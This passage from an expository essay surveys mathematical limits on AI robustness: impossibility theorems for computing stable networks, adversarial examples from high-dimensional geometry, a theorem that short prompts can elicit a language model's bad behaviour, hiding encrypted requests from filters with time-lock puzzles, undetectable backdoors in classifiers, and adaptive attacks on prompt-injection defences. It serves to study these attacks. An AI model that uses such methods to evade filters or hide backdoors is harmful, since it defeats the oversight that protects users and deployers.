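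Proponents of the arguments can reply that nobody uses these finite limits to solve the halting problem for a laptop. Programmers treat a laptop's memory as unlimited because searching through all its states is as impossible in practice as an infinite search. An attacker and a defender who each have only a few years have little reason to care whether the search would end after 10^5,000,000 steps or never.

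This reply is reasonable, but the size of the search doesn't prove that verification is hard. The museum chatbot with two hundred fixed answers can receive just as many prompts, yet its owner can check it by reading the answers. The small ReLU network with one input had infinitely many inputs between 1.6 and 2.4, but checking the two ends was enough. Showing that a system is too hard to verify requires a proof that every method is slow, including methods that don't try the prompts one by one. Such a proof would have to come from complexity theory, since it doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem or Turing's.

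Complexity theory has a version of the diagonal argument for finite computations. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. It follows, much as in Panigrahy and Sharan's argument about time limits, that no general method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits in N can predict whether an arbitrary program will stop within N steps. For an agent that may write any program, this supports much of what the halting problem seemed to show, without requiring unlimited memory.

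The results for neural networks are less decisive. When inputs are limited to a practical length, finding a text that an encoder accepts is NP-complete, much as finding an adversarial example is for fixed ReLU networks, so a fast method that works for every encoder is unlikely but not ruled out. The hardness proofs use networks built to check tile puzzles or count to enormous numbers, and nobody has shown that a company's trained spam filter is equally hard to analyze. Bergsträßer and his co-authors suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot contain such large counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

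Complexity theory also describes how the amount of computation needed grows as problems get larger, so its standard theorems do not set a minimum for one chatbot with a fixed context window. A developer may find a short proof for that chatbot, or design the chatbot so that one exists. Ruling this out would require showing that every proof about it is too long to find or check, and counting the chatbot's possible prompts does not show that.

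## Robust networks that exist but cannot be computed

A company has to build a robust network before anyone can verify it. Marro and Lombardi showed that finding robust weights can be much harder than checking them, but an algorithm with enough time could still find them. Some mathematicians make the stronger claim that there are good networks no algorithm can produce, however long it runs and however much data it has. Training would then have a limit of the kind Turing proved, which would support the third reading of "unattainable", that secure systems exist but nobody can find one.

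### Three levels of accuracy

*The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) contains the best-known result of this kind, which concerns networks that reconstruct images instead of classifying them. To save time, an MRI scanner may take fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many images fit the same measurements. The measurements are y = Ax, where x is the unknown image and A describes how the scanner measures. A common method picks the image that fits and whose numbers have the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This tends to favour images that a few non-zero numbers can describe.

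For any scanner and any finite list of measurements, there is a network that gives a correct solution for everything on the list. This is not surprising, since a large enough network can fit any finite number of points. The main theorem is about finding such a network. For any whole number K above 2 and any L, Colbrook and his co-authors construct an infinite family of problems with three properties:

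1. No algorithm can produce a network with K correct digits, meaning an error of at most 10^−K, for every problem in the family. An algorithm that makes random choices cannot do so with a probability above one half.
2. An algorithm can produce networks with K − 1 correct digits, but there is no limit to the amount of training data it may need.
3. An algorithm can produce networks with K − 2 correct digits from only L pieces of training data.

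If K is 3 and L is 1, an error of 0.001 cannot be achieved, an error of 0.01 may require an arbitrarily large amount of data, and an error of 0.1 requires only one piece of data. By the usual measures, none of these problems magnifies errors strongly.

The theorem fixes K first and then constructs a family to match, so it does not set a limit of two digits for MRI scans, or any other limit for an existing problem. For another family, the limit could be ten digits.

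### Why more digits do not help

The algorithm in the theorem receives only approximations of A and y. It can request an arbitrarily small error, but not zero. The training data also contain solutions, but these are approximate solutions to the approximate problem.

A much smaller problem than those in the paper shows why this matters. Suppose b is a number close to 1, and we want numbers u and v such that u + bv = 1, with |u| + |v| as small as possible. If b is greater than 1, the best choice is u = 0 and v = 1/b. If b is less than 1, the best choice is u = 1 and v = 0. If b is 1, both choices are equally good, and so is u = v = ½.

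Suppose b is exactly 1 and every approximation the algorithm receives is also 1. It has to stop at some point and answer, say after reading b to 30 decimal places. It could have received the same approximations if b had been 1 + 10^−40 or 1 − 10^−40. The correct answers in those two cases are practically (0, 1) and (1, 0). They are 1.41 apart, so the algorithm's answer is at least 0.7 away from one of them. Requesting another thousand digits would not help, because b could differ from 1 in a later digit. The training data would not help either, since (½, ½) is a correct solution for the approximation b = 1.

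The task becomes possible if we relax the requirements. If an error of 0.71 is acceptable, the algorithm can always output (½, ½) without reading b. If we exclude the case b = 1, the algorithm can read closer and closer approximations until they show whether b is above or below 1. It will always succeed, but nobody can tell in advance how many digits it will need. The theorem's three levels differ in a similar way, although they all occur within one family.

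The algorithm could also toss a coin to choose between (0, 1) and (1, 0). It would then be right with a probability of at least one half, and no method can guarantee more, but it could not check its guess. Colbrook and his co-authors, citing *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021), say that for their own problems, too, it is typically impossible to check whether an algorithm has failed. Nobody could therefore trust an algorithm that succeeds half the time.

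They also trained two kinds of network on 8,000 examples with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. For the family with K = 3, the errors were about 0.0030 and 0.0026, small enough for two correct digits but not three. Making the data a million times more accurate did not reduce the errors. These results agree with the theorem, although testing two kinds of network doesn't cover every possible algorithm.

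One could object that the theorem asks for too much, since an almost optimal solution is fine for many purposes. If b is 1 + 10^−40, the wrong answer (1, 0) has a total size only about 10^−40 above the minimum. But if u and v were the brightness of two spots in a medical scan, this answer and the correct one would put the bright spot in different places. In the slides *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook identifies the general difficulty that a solution can be almost optimal and still be far from every optimal one.

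### Networks with a guarantee

In the example, the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the measurements 1 and b, which are almost equal. The problem would disappear if different images always gave clearly different measurements. This can't hold for all images when there are fewer measurements than pixels, but it can hold for all images of a certain kind.

Colbrook and colleagues consider images that consist mostly of a few wavelets, which are simple patterns of different sizes and positions. Most natural images fit this description well. When the measurements distinguish such images clearly enough, an algorithm can construct a stable and accurate network, which the paper calls a FIRENET (fast iterative restarted network). Its layers carry out the steps of a known optimisation method. One part of its error is proportional to the noise in the measurements and to how far the image departs from the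 expected kind. The rest shrinks exponentially as layers are added. This error bound holds for every change to the measurements, including one chosen by an attacker. For the type of measurement that MRI scanners make, a suitable random choice of measurements distinguishes the images clearly enough with high probability.

In a test on a brain scan, the researchers searched for small changes to the measurements that would distort the image most. The changes they found for AUTOMAP, an earlier network, distorted it completely. For the FIRENET, they searched harder and allowed changes at least as large, but the error in the image was never much larger than the change to the measurements.

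A network that always outputs a blank image is also perfectly stable but useless, like the filter that refuses every prompt. Less extreme networks can also be stable but inaccurate. Colbrook and his co-authors trained one on noisy measurements of pictures of ellipses, and it withstood the worst changes they could find. But when they added the words "Can u see it?" to a picture in small letters, the network almost erased them. A network that did this to a medical scan could hide a small tumour. The FIRENET kept the words, though its guarantee covers only images that a few wavelets can describe.

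### A clue that an attacker can erase

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) applies similar ideas to classifiers. Its first theorem is that, for certain classification problems, training with a fixed number of layers and of units in each layer can produce only networks that are inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks with other dimensions exist.

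The construction uses points with two or more coordinates. The correct class depends only on the first coordinate, which runs from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, the class changes at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the classes form stripes that get narrower towards 0. In the data, the second coordinate is 0 for every point in one class and a tiny number δ for every point in the other. A small network can therefore classify all the examples correctly using only the second coordinate. But an attacker can make this network misclassify a point whose second coordinate is δ by changing that coordinate to 0.

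Without the clue, the network has to change its answer at every stripe. Along a line, a ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces, and the network's dimensions limit how many pieces there can be. If the data cover enough stripes, the network cannot change its answer often enough and misclassifies some of the altered points. A larger network can change its answer at every stripe in the data.

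The paper presents this as a case where accurate and stable networks exist but today's training methods do not find them. But when the architecture is fixed, no network of that size is both accurate and stable on these data. The obstacle is the size of the network, so unlimited computing power would not remove it. Adding enough units would, which is not true of an undecidable problem.

The theorem also requires a great deal of data. Apart from a constant factor, it needs at least P^1.5 examples, where P is the result of adding one to the number of units in each hidden layer and multiplying these numbers together. For two hidden layers of 100 units each, that is about a million examples. For ten such layers it is about 10^30, far more than any data set contains. Developers with more data can also choose a larger network, which raises the requirement. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that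 their theorem does not show that instability is incurable, and conclude that a cure requires a different methodology. Even their stable network is guaranteed to withstand only very small changes, and the guaranteed distance is 10,000 times smaller with ten times as many examples.

The idea of a fragile clue may still explain some failures of real classifiers, and the paper cites an experimental study of that effect.

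Their second theorem states that, for suitable training sets, a best-fitting network exists but no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute its answers on the training examples with probability above one half. An algorithm that reads the coordinates to finite accuracy cannot tell whether δ is tiny or zero, which is the same obstacle as with b = 1. If δ is tiny, some network of the given size fits all the labels, but if it is zero, there may be none. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) similarly proves that no algorithm can find the best weights for a certain small network in every case. It adds that this applies to the weights and not to the function the network computes, since networks with different weights can behave almost identically.

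### Learning against an attacker who uses proofs

*On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) studies learners that receive labelled examples and must output a classifier that makes few errors on new examples, even after an attacker has changed the new examples. The paper presents classes of classifiers that an algorithm can learn when there is no attacker. When there is one, some mathematical function from examples to classifiers still succeeds, but no algorithm does. Rounding plays no part in these results because the inputs are whole numbers.

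One of their proofs uses three inputs. Half of the examples are P, labelled 1, one sixth are Q, also labelled 1, and one third are R, labelled 0. The attacker can change R into Q, so no classifier can be right about both under attack. The attacker can also change P and R into the same new input, but only if that input encodes a valid proof of a certain logical formula. Anyone can check whether a particular change is permitted, because checking a proof is easy.

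If the formula has no proof, the best classifier misclassifies Q and is wrong on one sixth of the examples. If the formula has a proof, P and R also conflict, so the best classifier misclassifies R instead and is wrong on one third. A successful learner must therefore label Q as 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so we could use its label for Q to tell whether the formula has a proof. No algorithm can determine this for every formula.

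Another proof uses a problem called TwoHalt, in which a solver is given two programs and must identify which one stops if exactly one does. If neither stops, the solver must still give an answer, but any answer is accepted. This resembles the equation u + bv = 1, if b is slightly above 1 when only the first program stops, slightly below 1 when only the second does, and exactly 1 when neither does. No algorithm solves TwoHalt, because each program could run the solver on the pair and do the opposite of its answer.

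Gourdeau and colleagues also show that being able to check every classifier in a class is neither necessary nor sufficient for robust learning. For one class, no algorithm can determine for every classifier and input whether an attack will succeed, yet an algorithm can learn robustly by considering only classifiers it can check, which always include one of the best. For another class, an algorithm can check every classifier, but none can learn robustly if it has to choose from that class and the examples may not fit any member perfectly.

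These impossibility results require infinitely many inputs and an attacker who can change one input into infinitely many others. The paper also gives a simple case where learning works because an algorithm can list the classifiers in a class and check each one against all permitted attacks on the examples. The algorithm goes through the list until it finds a classifier without errors, provided there is one. That classifier will probably also do well on new examples if the class is not too varied. For ReLU networks and limited changes to each pixel, the check is possible, but searching through all networks would be far too slow.

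### The comparison with Gödel and Turing

A University of Cambridge press release on work by Colbrook and his co-authors said that "AI generally suffers from inherent limitations due to a century-old mathematical paradox". The "paradox" refers to the theorems of Gödel and Turing, which are not paradoxes.

The comparison with Turing is partly right. Hansen says in the press release that some problems remain unsolvable regardless of computing power and running time, which is true of both results. In both cases, a program that can change its answer will also end up with the correct one, but nobody can be sure that an answer is final. It can answer "runs forever" about another program and change its answer if that program stops, or answer (1, 0) to the equation and change its answer if b turns out to be above 1. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024)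 describes the solvability complexity index, the system behind these proofs, which classifies problems by how many such limiting processes they need.

But the cause is different. Colbrook and his co-authors point out that their theorem would hold even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. Such a machine could solve TwoHalt by examining the two programs, but it could not determine whether a measured b is exactly 1, because it would have no program to examine and could only request more digits. Antun describes this better in the press release: "you can never get the perfect information to build the required neural network".

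The comparison with Gödel is weaker. His theorem is about statements without a proof, whereas Colbrook and his co-authors prove in every case that the network exists. Bastounis and colleagues point out this difference. No algorithm can decide for every Diophantine equation whether it has a solution, so some equations must have no proof either way, because otherwise a search for proofs would settle them all. This reasoning doesn't apply to networks, because exact training data may have infinitely many digits, and an algorithm can't search for proofs about data it can never fully read. Mathematicians can therefore prove that every network exists even when no algorithm can compute them.

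"AI generally" is also too broad. The theorem covers families of problems that mathematicians constructed for the purpose, and under it every algorithm fails on some problem in each family, but not necessarily on most. The press release says that AI can be reliable in specific areas, but omits that an algorithm can reach K − 1 digits on the same problems. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), a paper on medical imaging, says more accurately that such networks "can and cannot be computed under different conditions".

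The theorem also doesn't involve an attacker. The errors come from not knowing the scanner and the measurements exactly, and a network accurate to one digit fewer than the ideal one is not necessarily easy to fool. A hospital's computer stores b with a finite number of digits, and an algorithm can solve the problem exactly for that stored number. But it may be unable to determine whether this solution is close to the one for the real scanner.

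## Limits from geometry, statistics and cryptography

Some of the strongest impossibility results about robustness come from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the statistics of language models, and cryptography, rather than from the work of Gödel or Turing. Unlike the undecidability of the halting problem, these results apply to finite systems, but each depends on assumptions about the data, the model or the attacker that may not hold in practice.

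### Almost everything is near the equator

A picture made of 10,000 numbers is a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Suppose all such points lie on a sphere of radius 1, so that the squares of each point's coordinates add up to 1. The average square is then 1/10,000, and each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. If we call one direction "north", a point's height above the equator is one such coordinate, so a point 0.1 from the equator is ten standard deviations out. Practically the whole surface therefore lies within 0.1 of the equator, whichever direction we chose.

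A classifier that gives the northern half one label and the southern half another therefore has its boundary close to almost every point. No other way of dividing the sphere in half avoids this, because among all regions that cover half the sphere, a half-sphere has the fewest outside points within any given distance of it. Mathematicians call the general phenomenon concentration of measure.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a bound from it. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. Let *n* be the number of dimensions, ε the distance an attacker may move a point along the surface, and V the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the whole sphere. The share of the class that the classifier gets right and that no attack can move to another label is at most

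V × √(π/8) × e^(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2)

If two classes each fill half the sphere evenly, V is 2. For *n* = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −49.995 and the safe share is at most about 2.4 × 10^−22. A distance of 0.1 is short on this sphere, where two random points are about 1.41 apart. In 100 dimensions, the same formula allows up to 76% of the class to be safe.

The bound holds for every classifier, even one that is always right, because Shafahi and his co-authors count any move that changes the label as a successful attack, including a move across the true boundary between the classes. When each class fills half the sphere, a perfect classifier is therefore open to attack at nearly every point, although all its answers are correct. The theorem is worrying only if small changes don't change the true class, as was the case with the panda.

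### A small error rate is enough

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem without this ambiguity. One class is a sphere of radius 1 and the other is a larger sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre, so no small change turns a member of one class into a member of the other. A perfect classifier exists and has no adversarial examples on either sphere. But if a classifier gets even a small share of the inner sphere wrong, almost every point has an error nearby. The average distance to the nearest error is at most about

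Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*n*

where *p* is the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere and Φ⁻¹, as before, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 99% accuracy in 10,000 dimensions, the distance is 2.33/100, or about 0.023. Even if all the errors were packed as tightly as possible around the north pole, they would extend down to a height of 0.023, because only 1% of the sphere is higher than that. To double the distance, the classifier would have to reduce its errors from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

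In an experiment with 500 dimensions, Gilmer and his co-authors trained a ReLU network on 50 million points. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but a deliberate search found errors on the inner sphere, on average 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

They also trained a simpler network whose structure suited the problem. With 50 million points, it reached a perfect solution. With one million, it again passed 20 million random tests, but more than half of its 500 coefficients lay outside the range that perfect accuracy requires. When they started the same network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, its average loss improved, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

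Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space where measure concentrates. They proved first that the points close to the error set make up at least half of the space, and then that the points close to that half make up nearly all of it. One such space is the set of strings of *n* random bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) reports an earlier result that an attacker who changes a number of bits proportional to √*n* can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. In a random string of 10,000 bits, the number of ones has a standard deviation of 50, so changing about 116 bits is enough to reach 50%, and changing about 233 is enough to reach 99%.

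These results establish that adversarial examples exist, but an attacker also has to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an algorithm can do this in polynomial time if the parts of the input are independent of one another and the original error rate is not negligible.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply the argument to training data. A training set of *m* examples is a point in a space with one coordinate for each example. An attacker who replaces roughly √*m* of the examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, can make a rare failure of a learning algorithm almost certain. For a million examples, √*m* is 1,000. The replacements can all have correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

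*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes the two kinds of limit. The bound from Gilmer et al. follows from a classifier's ordinary errors and disappears when there are none, while the bound from Shafahi et al. comes from the geometry of the problem and holds for every classifier.

### Real images do not fill the space

Random points on a sphere look like noise, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. V in the formula by Shafahi and colleagues can then be so large that the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out.

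Shafahi and his co-authors proved a similar bound for images whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. The bound is strong when the attacker is limited in the total straight-line distance between the original and altered images. It is much weaker when the limit applies to each pixel value separately, as in the panda photograph. For a limit of 0.007 per value, their simplest formula puts the maximum share of safe images above 100%, even if the images are evenly spread, so it rules nothing out.

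Shafahi and his co-authors also tested whether having more dimensions makes images easier to attack. Replacing each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit with a block of four identical pixels gives the picture four times as many dimensions. They proved that this doesn't change the best possible robustness, once we allow for all distances having doubled. They then compared enlarged digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, with small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, even after training on adversarial examples. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which makes them less concentrated. They conclude that asking whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

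Other researchers have measured how much vulnerability the geometry of real data explains. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. In most settings, *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) also found a large gap between the best trained classifiers and the limit that concentration imposes.

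Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved these estimates in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For CIFAR-10 photographs and an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, they estimated that concentration alone would still allow an imperfect classifier to be robust on more than 93% of the photographs. They conclude that concentration is not the main reason today's classifiers are vulnerable on such data. They did not build a classifier that reaches this figure, and there may be other obstacles to doing so.

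*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives an example of data that the bound does not constrain. One class lies on the sphere within 0.1 of a point P, so densely concentrated around P that V is infinite. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 10,000 dimensions, almost all of the second class is near the equator, about 1.57 from P. A classifier with its boundary 0.7 from P can therefore withstand any change of up to 0.5 for the whole first class and almost all of the second. That is five times the distance at which evenly spread classes had almost no safe points.

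Pal and his co-authors also proved a partial converse. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its data in a part of the space whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This concentration does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might be concentrated in the same small region. They proved that one does exist if the regions are also well separated, but the proof does not in general provide a way to find it.

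They cite human vision as evidence that photographs may meet such conditions. People still classify photographs well, though not perfectly, after the small changes that fool neural networks. If geometry ruled out every robust classifier of photographs, it would rule out people too. The comparison is slightly circular, since human judgement usually determines which label counts as correct, but it does show that there is a stable way to label most photographs.

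*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the geometric argument to convolutional networks (a common type of image classifier) with random weights. The paper also mentions that even when a robust classifier exists, training one can take far more data or far more computation than training an ordinary one.

### A few sentences can change the odds

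Language models have a statistical weakness that does not depend on distances between inputs. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the bad source has weight α, which may be tiny. The model behaves as if it had chosen one source at the start and was continuing that source's text. A prompt that is more typical of the bad source than of the good one makes the bad source more likely to be the one in use, just as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses.

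Suppose α is one in a billion and a typical sentence from the bad source is e^5, or about 148, times as likely under the bad source as under the good one. Each such sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad source by 148. After four sentences, the odds have risen from one in a billion to about one to two. After five, they are about 71 to one, and the model behaves almost exactly like the bad source.

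The theorem scores each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. If the bad source has an average score of at most γ, where γ is negative, some prompt lowers the model's average score to below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where β measures how much an average sentence reveals about its source (5 in the example) and the logarithms are natural. For α = 10^−9 and ε = 0.1, the result is about five sentences. For α = 10^−18, it is about nine. Training that makes bad behaviour a billion times rarer therefore forces the attacker to write only about four more sentences.

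Wolf and his co-authors also considered three common defences:

- A fixed opening prompt that tells the model to behave well can lengthen the attack in proportion to its own length.
- In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and shift the odds back towards the good source, so the attacker may have to write more.
- Choosing the best of 1,000 replies adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the sum in brackets, which is less than two sentences in the example.

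None of the three defences rules out an attack under the theorem's conditions, although Wolf and his co-authors note that limiting the length of prompts could prevent one in theory.

The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour, although it is usually summarised as showing that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be elicited. The bad source must have a fixed positive weight, must remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets, and must stay bad after every prompt. A model that writes a bad sentence with a probability of one in a million each time, whatever came before, does not meet these conditions, and no prompt makes its bad behaviour more likely. The theorem does not apply because this model writes *n* bad sentences in a row with a probability of only 10^(−6*n*), while a mixture with a persistently bad source would write long runs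 of bad text much more often.

Such a model would still not be perfectly secure if the attacker could try again. In a million attempts, he would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one bad sentence. Perfect security requires the probability of a prohibited reply to be exactly zero.

The theorem no longer applies in that case either. Wolf and his co-authors state that it covers training that weakens a behaviour without removing it. A developer could try to remove the behaviour from the model or add software that blocks every prohibited reply. Blocking reduces the probability of a prohibited reply to zero even if the model's bad source keeps its weight, but the software must recognise every such reply.

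Wolf and his co-authors tested the theory on Llama 2, a language model from 2023. They could not extract a bad source from the model, so they trained a separate copy to behave badly and used its sentences as prompts. The original model began to behave like the copy after a few sentences, in line with a predicted length of about three. They tested general attitudes, such as being disagreeable, which are probably easier to imitate than expert knowledge. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism for Llama 2 but does not show that every model is a mixture of the required kind.

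*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) examines a related trade-off by calculating the highest reward that training can achieve while keeping a model within a certain distance of the original. In its tests, picking the best of several replies came close to this limit. The result concerns how well alignment methods perform on average, so it does not determine whether an attacker can defeat them.

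### Requests behind a time lock

Glukhov and colleagues left open whether a filter could recognise encrypted requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, a filter cannot recognise them if it runs much faster than the model.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest and others introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the original version, the solver starts with a number and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. The puzzle's creator chose *n* as the product of two primes, *p* and *q*, and can use them to take a shortcut.

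For example, let *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11, and start with 2. A solver who squares ten times modulo 77 gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. This raises 2 to the power of 2^10, or 1,024. Someone who knows the primes can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and calculate 2^4 = 16. Anyone can find the primes when *n* is this small, but nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer when *n* has many hundreds of digits. The solver may then need billions of squarings, while the creator still needs only a few thousand steps.

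An attacker can use the solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The encrypted request looks like random bits, which a filter might flag, so he hides it in the wording of an innocent prompt. Suppose users are equally likely to write "Hello" or "Hi", to ask for a "recipe" or a "dish", and to need it on Monday or Tuesday. Each choice can stand for one bit. The attacker makes these choices according to the encrypted bits, and because those bits look random, his prompts look like other users' prompts.

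The model in the proof recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, so it can either block them all or let them all through.

The theorem depends on three assumptions:

1. Time-lock puzzles exist. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.
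2. Innocent prompts vary enough to hide the encrypted request. They do for a general chatbot, but not for a museum's list of two hundred questions.
3. The filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that an equally powerful filter would be pointless, because the company could use it in place of the model and would have to align it as well.

The last argument is not entirely convincing. A company might accept a slow filter if it trusted the filter but not the model, for example because the filter had a simpler task.

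A more important limit is that the theorem covers a model constructed for the proof, which contains a program for finding and solving hidden puzzles. An ordinary model would treat the attacker's prompt as a request for a recipe. If the attacker openly told the model to decode the wording, a filter could block the instruction. The theorem therefore supports only the conclusion that filters of this kind cannot make every possible model safe, although Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that safety "cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". They acknowledge that their model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

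If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key for encrypting messages to it, Ball and colleagues can replace the puzzle with ordinary encryption. Prompt filters that run in polynomial time then fail, even if they are more powerful than the model. This setup assumes that somebody has built the model to cooperate with attackers.

A filter could also reword each prompt, which might destroy the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues show that this defense fails if a suitable watermark exists, that is, a hidden mark in a text that survives the filter's edits. They say fully provable watermarking is still beyond the state of the art.

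A filter on the answers would catch plain bomb instructions even when the prompt looked innocent. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about answer filters, including ones slower than the model. For any model, they construct a second one that hides puzzles in its answers, and a measure of harm that depends on the puzzles' solutions. No efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart. But solving the puzzles takes exponential time, so a person who received such an answer could not find the solutions either. The theorem is more relevant to answers whose harm becomes apparent only in the real world, such as a complicated business plan whose effect nobody can foresee.

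### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company may also buy a network from someone it does not trust. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm returns an accurate classifier with a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

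Their first method uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the owner of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. The firm adds a check that changes the classifier's answer if the small details of an application contain a valid signature. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Even somebody who has seen several doctored applications cannot create a new one. The backdoor is protected only while the bank can do no more than submit applications, since the added check might be visible in the classifier's code.

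The second method works even if the bank can read every weight and has all the training data. Many training methods start with random numbers. The firm replaces them with numbers that look random but have a slight pattern in a secret direction, then does the rest of the training honestly. Moving an input in that direction changes the answer. Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that this works for two simple kinds of network, one of which has a single hidden layer of ReLUs. Any efficient test for the backdoor would solve a problem that cryptographers or complexity theorists believe is hard. The proof does not cover the deep networks that companies usually train.

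These backdoors limit what a verifier can do. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and somebody found an undetectable backdoor for it. The backdoored classifiers would have an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient algorithm could distinguish them from the robust ones. A fast, sound verifier that proved the robust classifiers robust would distinguish them, so no such verifier can exist for that training method. If such a verifier does exist for a training method, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor of this kind in its networks.

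A complete verifier for ReLU networks would still find the backdoor given enough time. The bank can also try to disable the backdoor without finding it. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the firm used them, although this is harder if the firm also designs the training method. Further training is less reliable, because backdoors that use signatures can survive it.

Adding random noise to every input, as in the certificates described earlier, can disable a backdoor if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes may be. But a firm that knows how much noise the bank will add can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and the noise required to disable that backdoor might make the classifier useless.

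### How these limits differ from the logical ones

The table compares what each result limits, whether it concerns existence or cost, and whether it applies to finite systems.

| Result | What it limits | Existence or cost | Finite systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing and Rice | Methods that predict what any program will do | No such method exists at any cost | Not covered if memory has a fixed limit |
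| Gödel and Chaitin | What one formal system can prove | Some truths have no proof in the system | A long enough search settles any precise question about a bounded system's behaviour |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Robustness of every classifier when the classes are widely spread | Adversarial examples exist | Covered |
| Gilmer and colleagues; Mahloujifar and colleagues | Robustness of classifiers that make some errors, when the data are widely spread | Adversarial examples exist, and in some spaces are cheap to find | Covered |
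| Wolf and colleagues | Models with a persistently bad source of text | A successful prompt of limited length exists | Covered if the prompt fits into the window |
| Ball and colleagues, on prompts | Filters much faster than the model | Cost: a slow enough filter can solve the puzzle | Covered, but only for specially constructed models |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Tests for backdoors by a dishonest trainer | Cost: an exhaustive search would find the backdoor | Covered |

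The existence results in the lower part of the table come closest to the first reading of "unattainable", that every useful system has a successful attack. They show that a nearby error or a short prompt exists, which the logical theorems do not. The backdoor result fits the second reading when the verifier's time is limited, because no efficient verifier can tell certain secure networks from insecure ones.

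The cryptographic results also rest on conjectures, unlike the theorems of Gödel and Turing. If somebody found a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, the time locks and signatures would fail, and defenders could detect the hidden requests and backdoors.

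## What attacks and defences show in practice

Finding out how hard a real product is to break requires attacking it, which researchers do with jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read for its user, such as an email or a web page, and the model then follows them.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences against these attacks. The designers of most of them had reported that almost no attack succeeded. But designers often test against a fixed list of known attacks, or against an automated attack not adapted to their defence. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and set no tight limit on computing power. Their programs proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt.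 The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

| Approach | Defence | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Train the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
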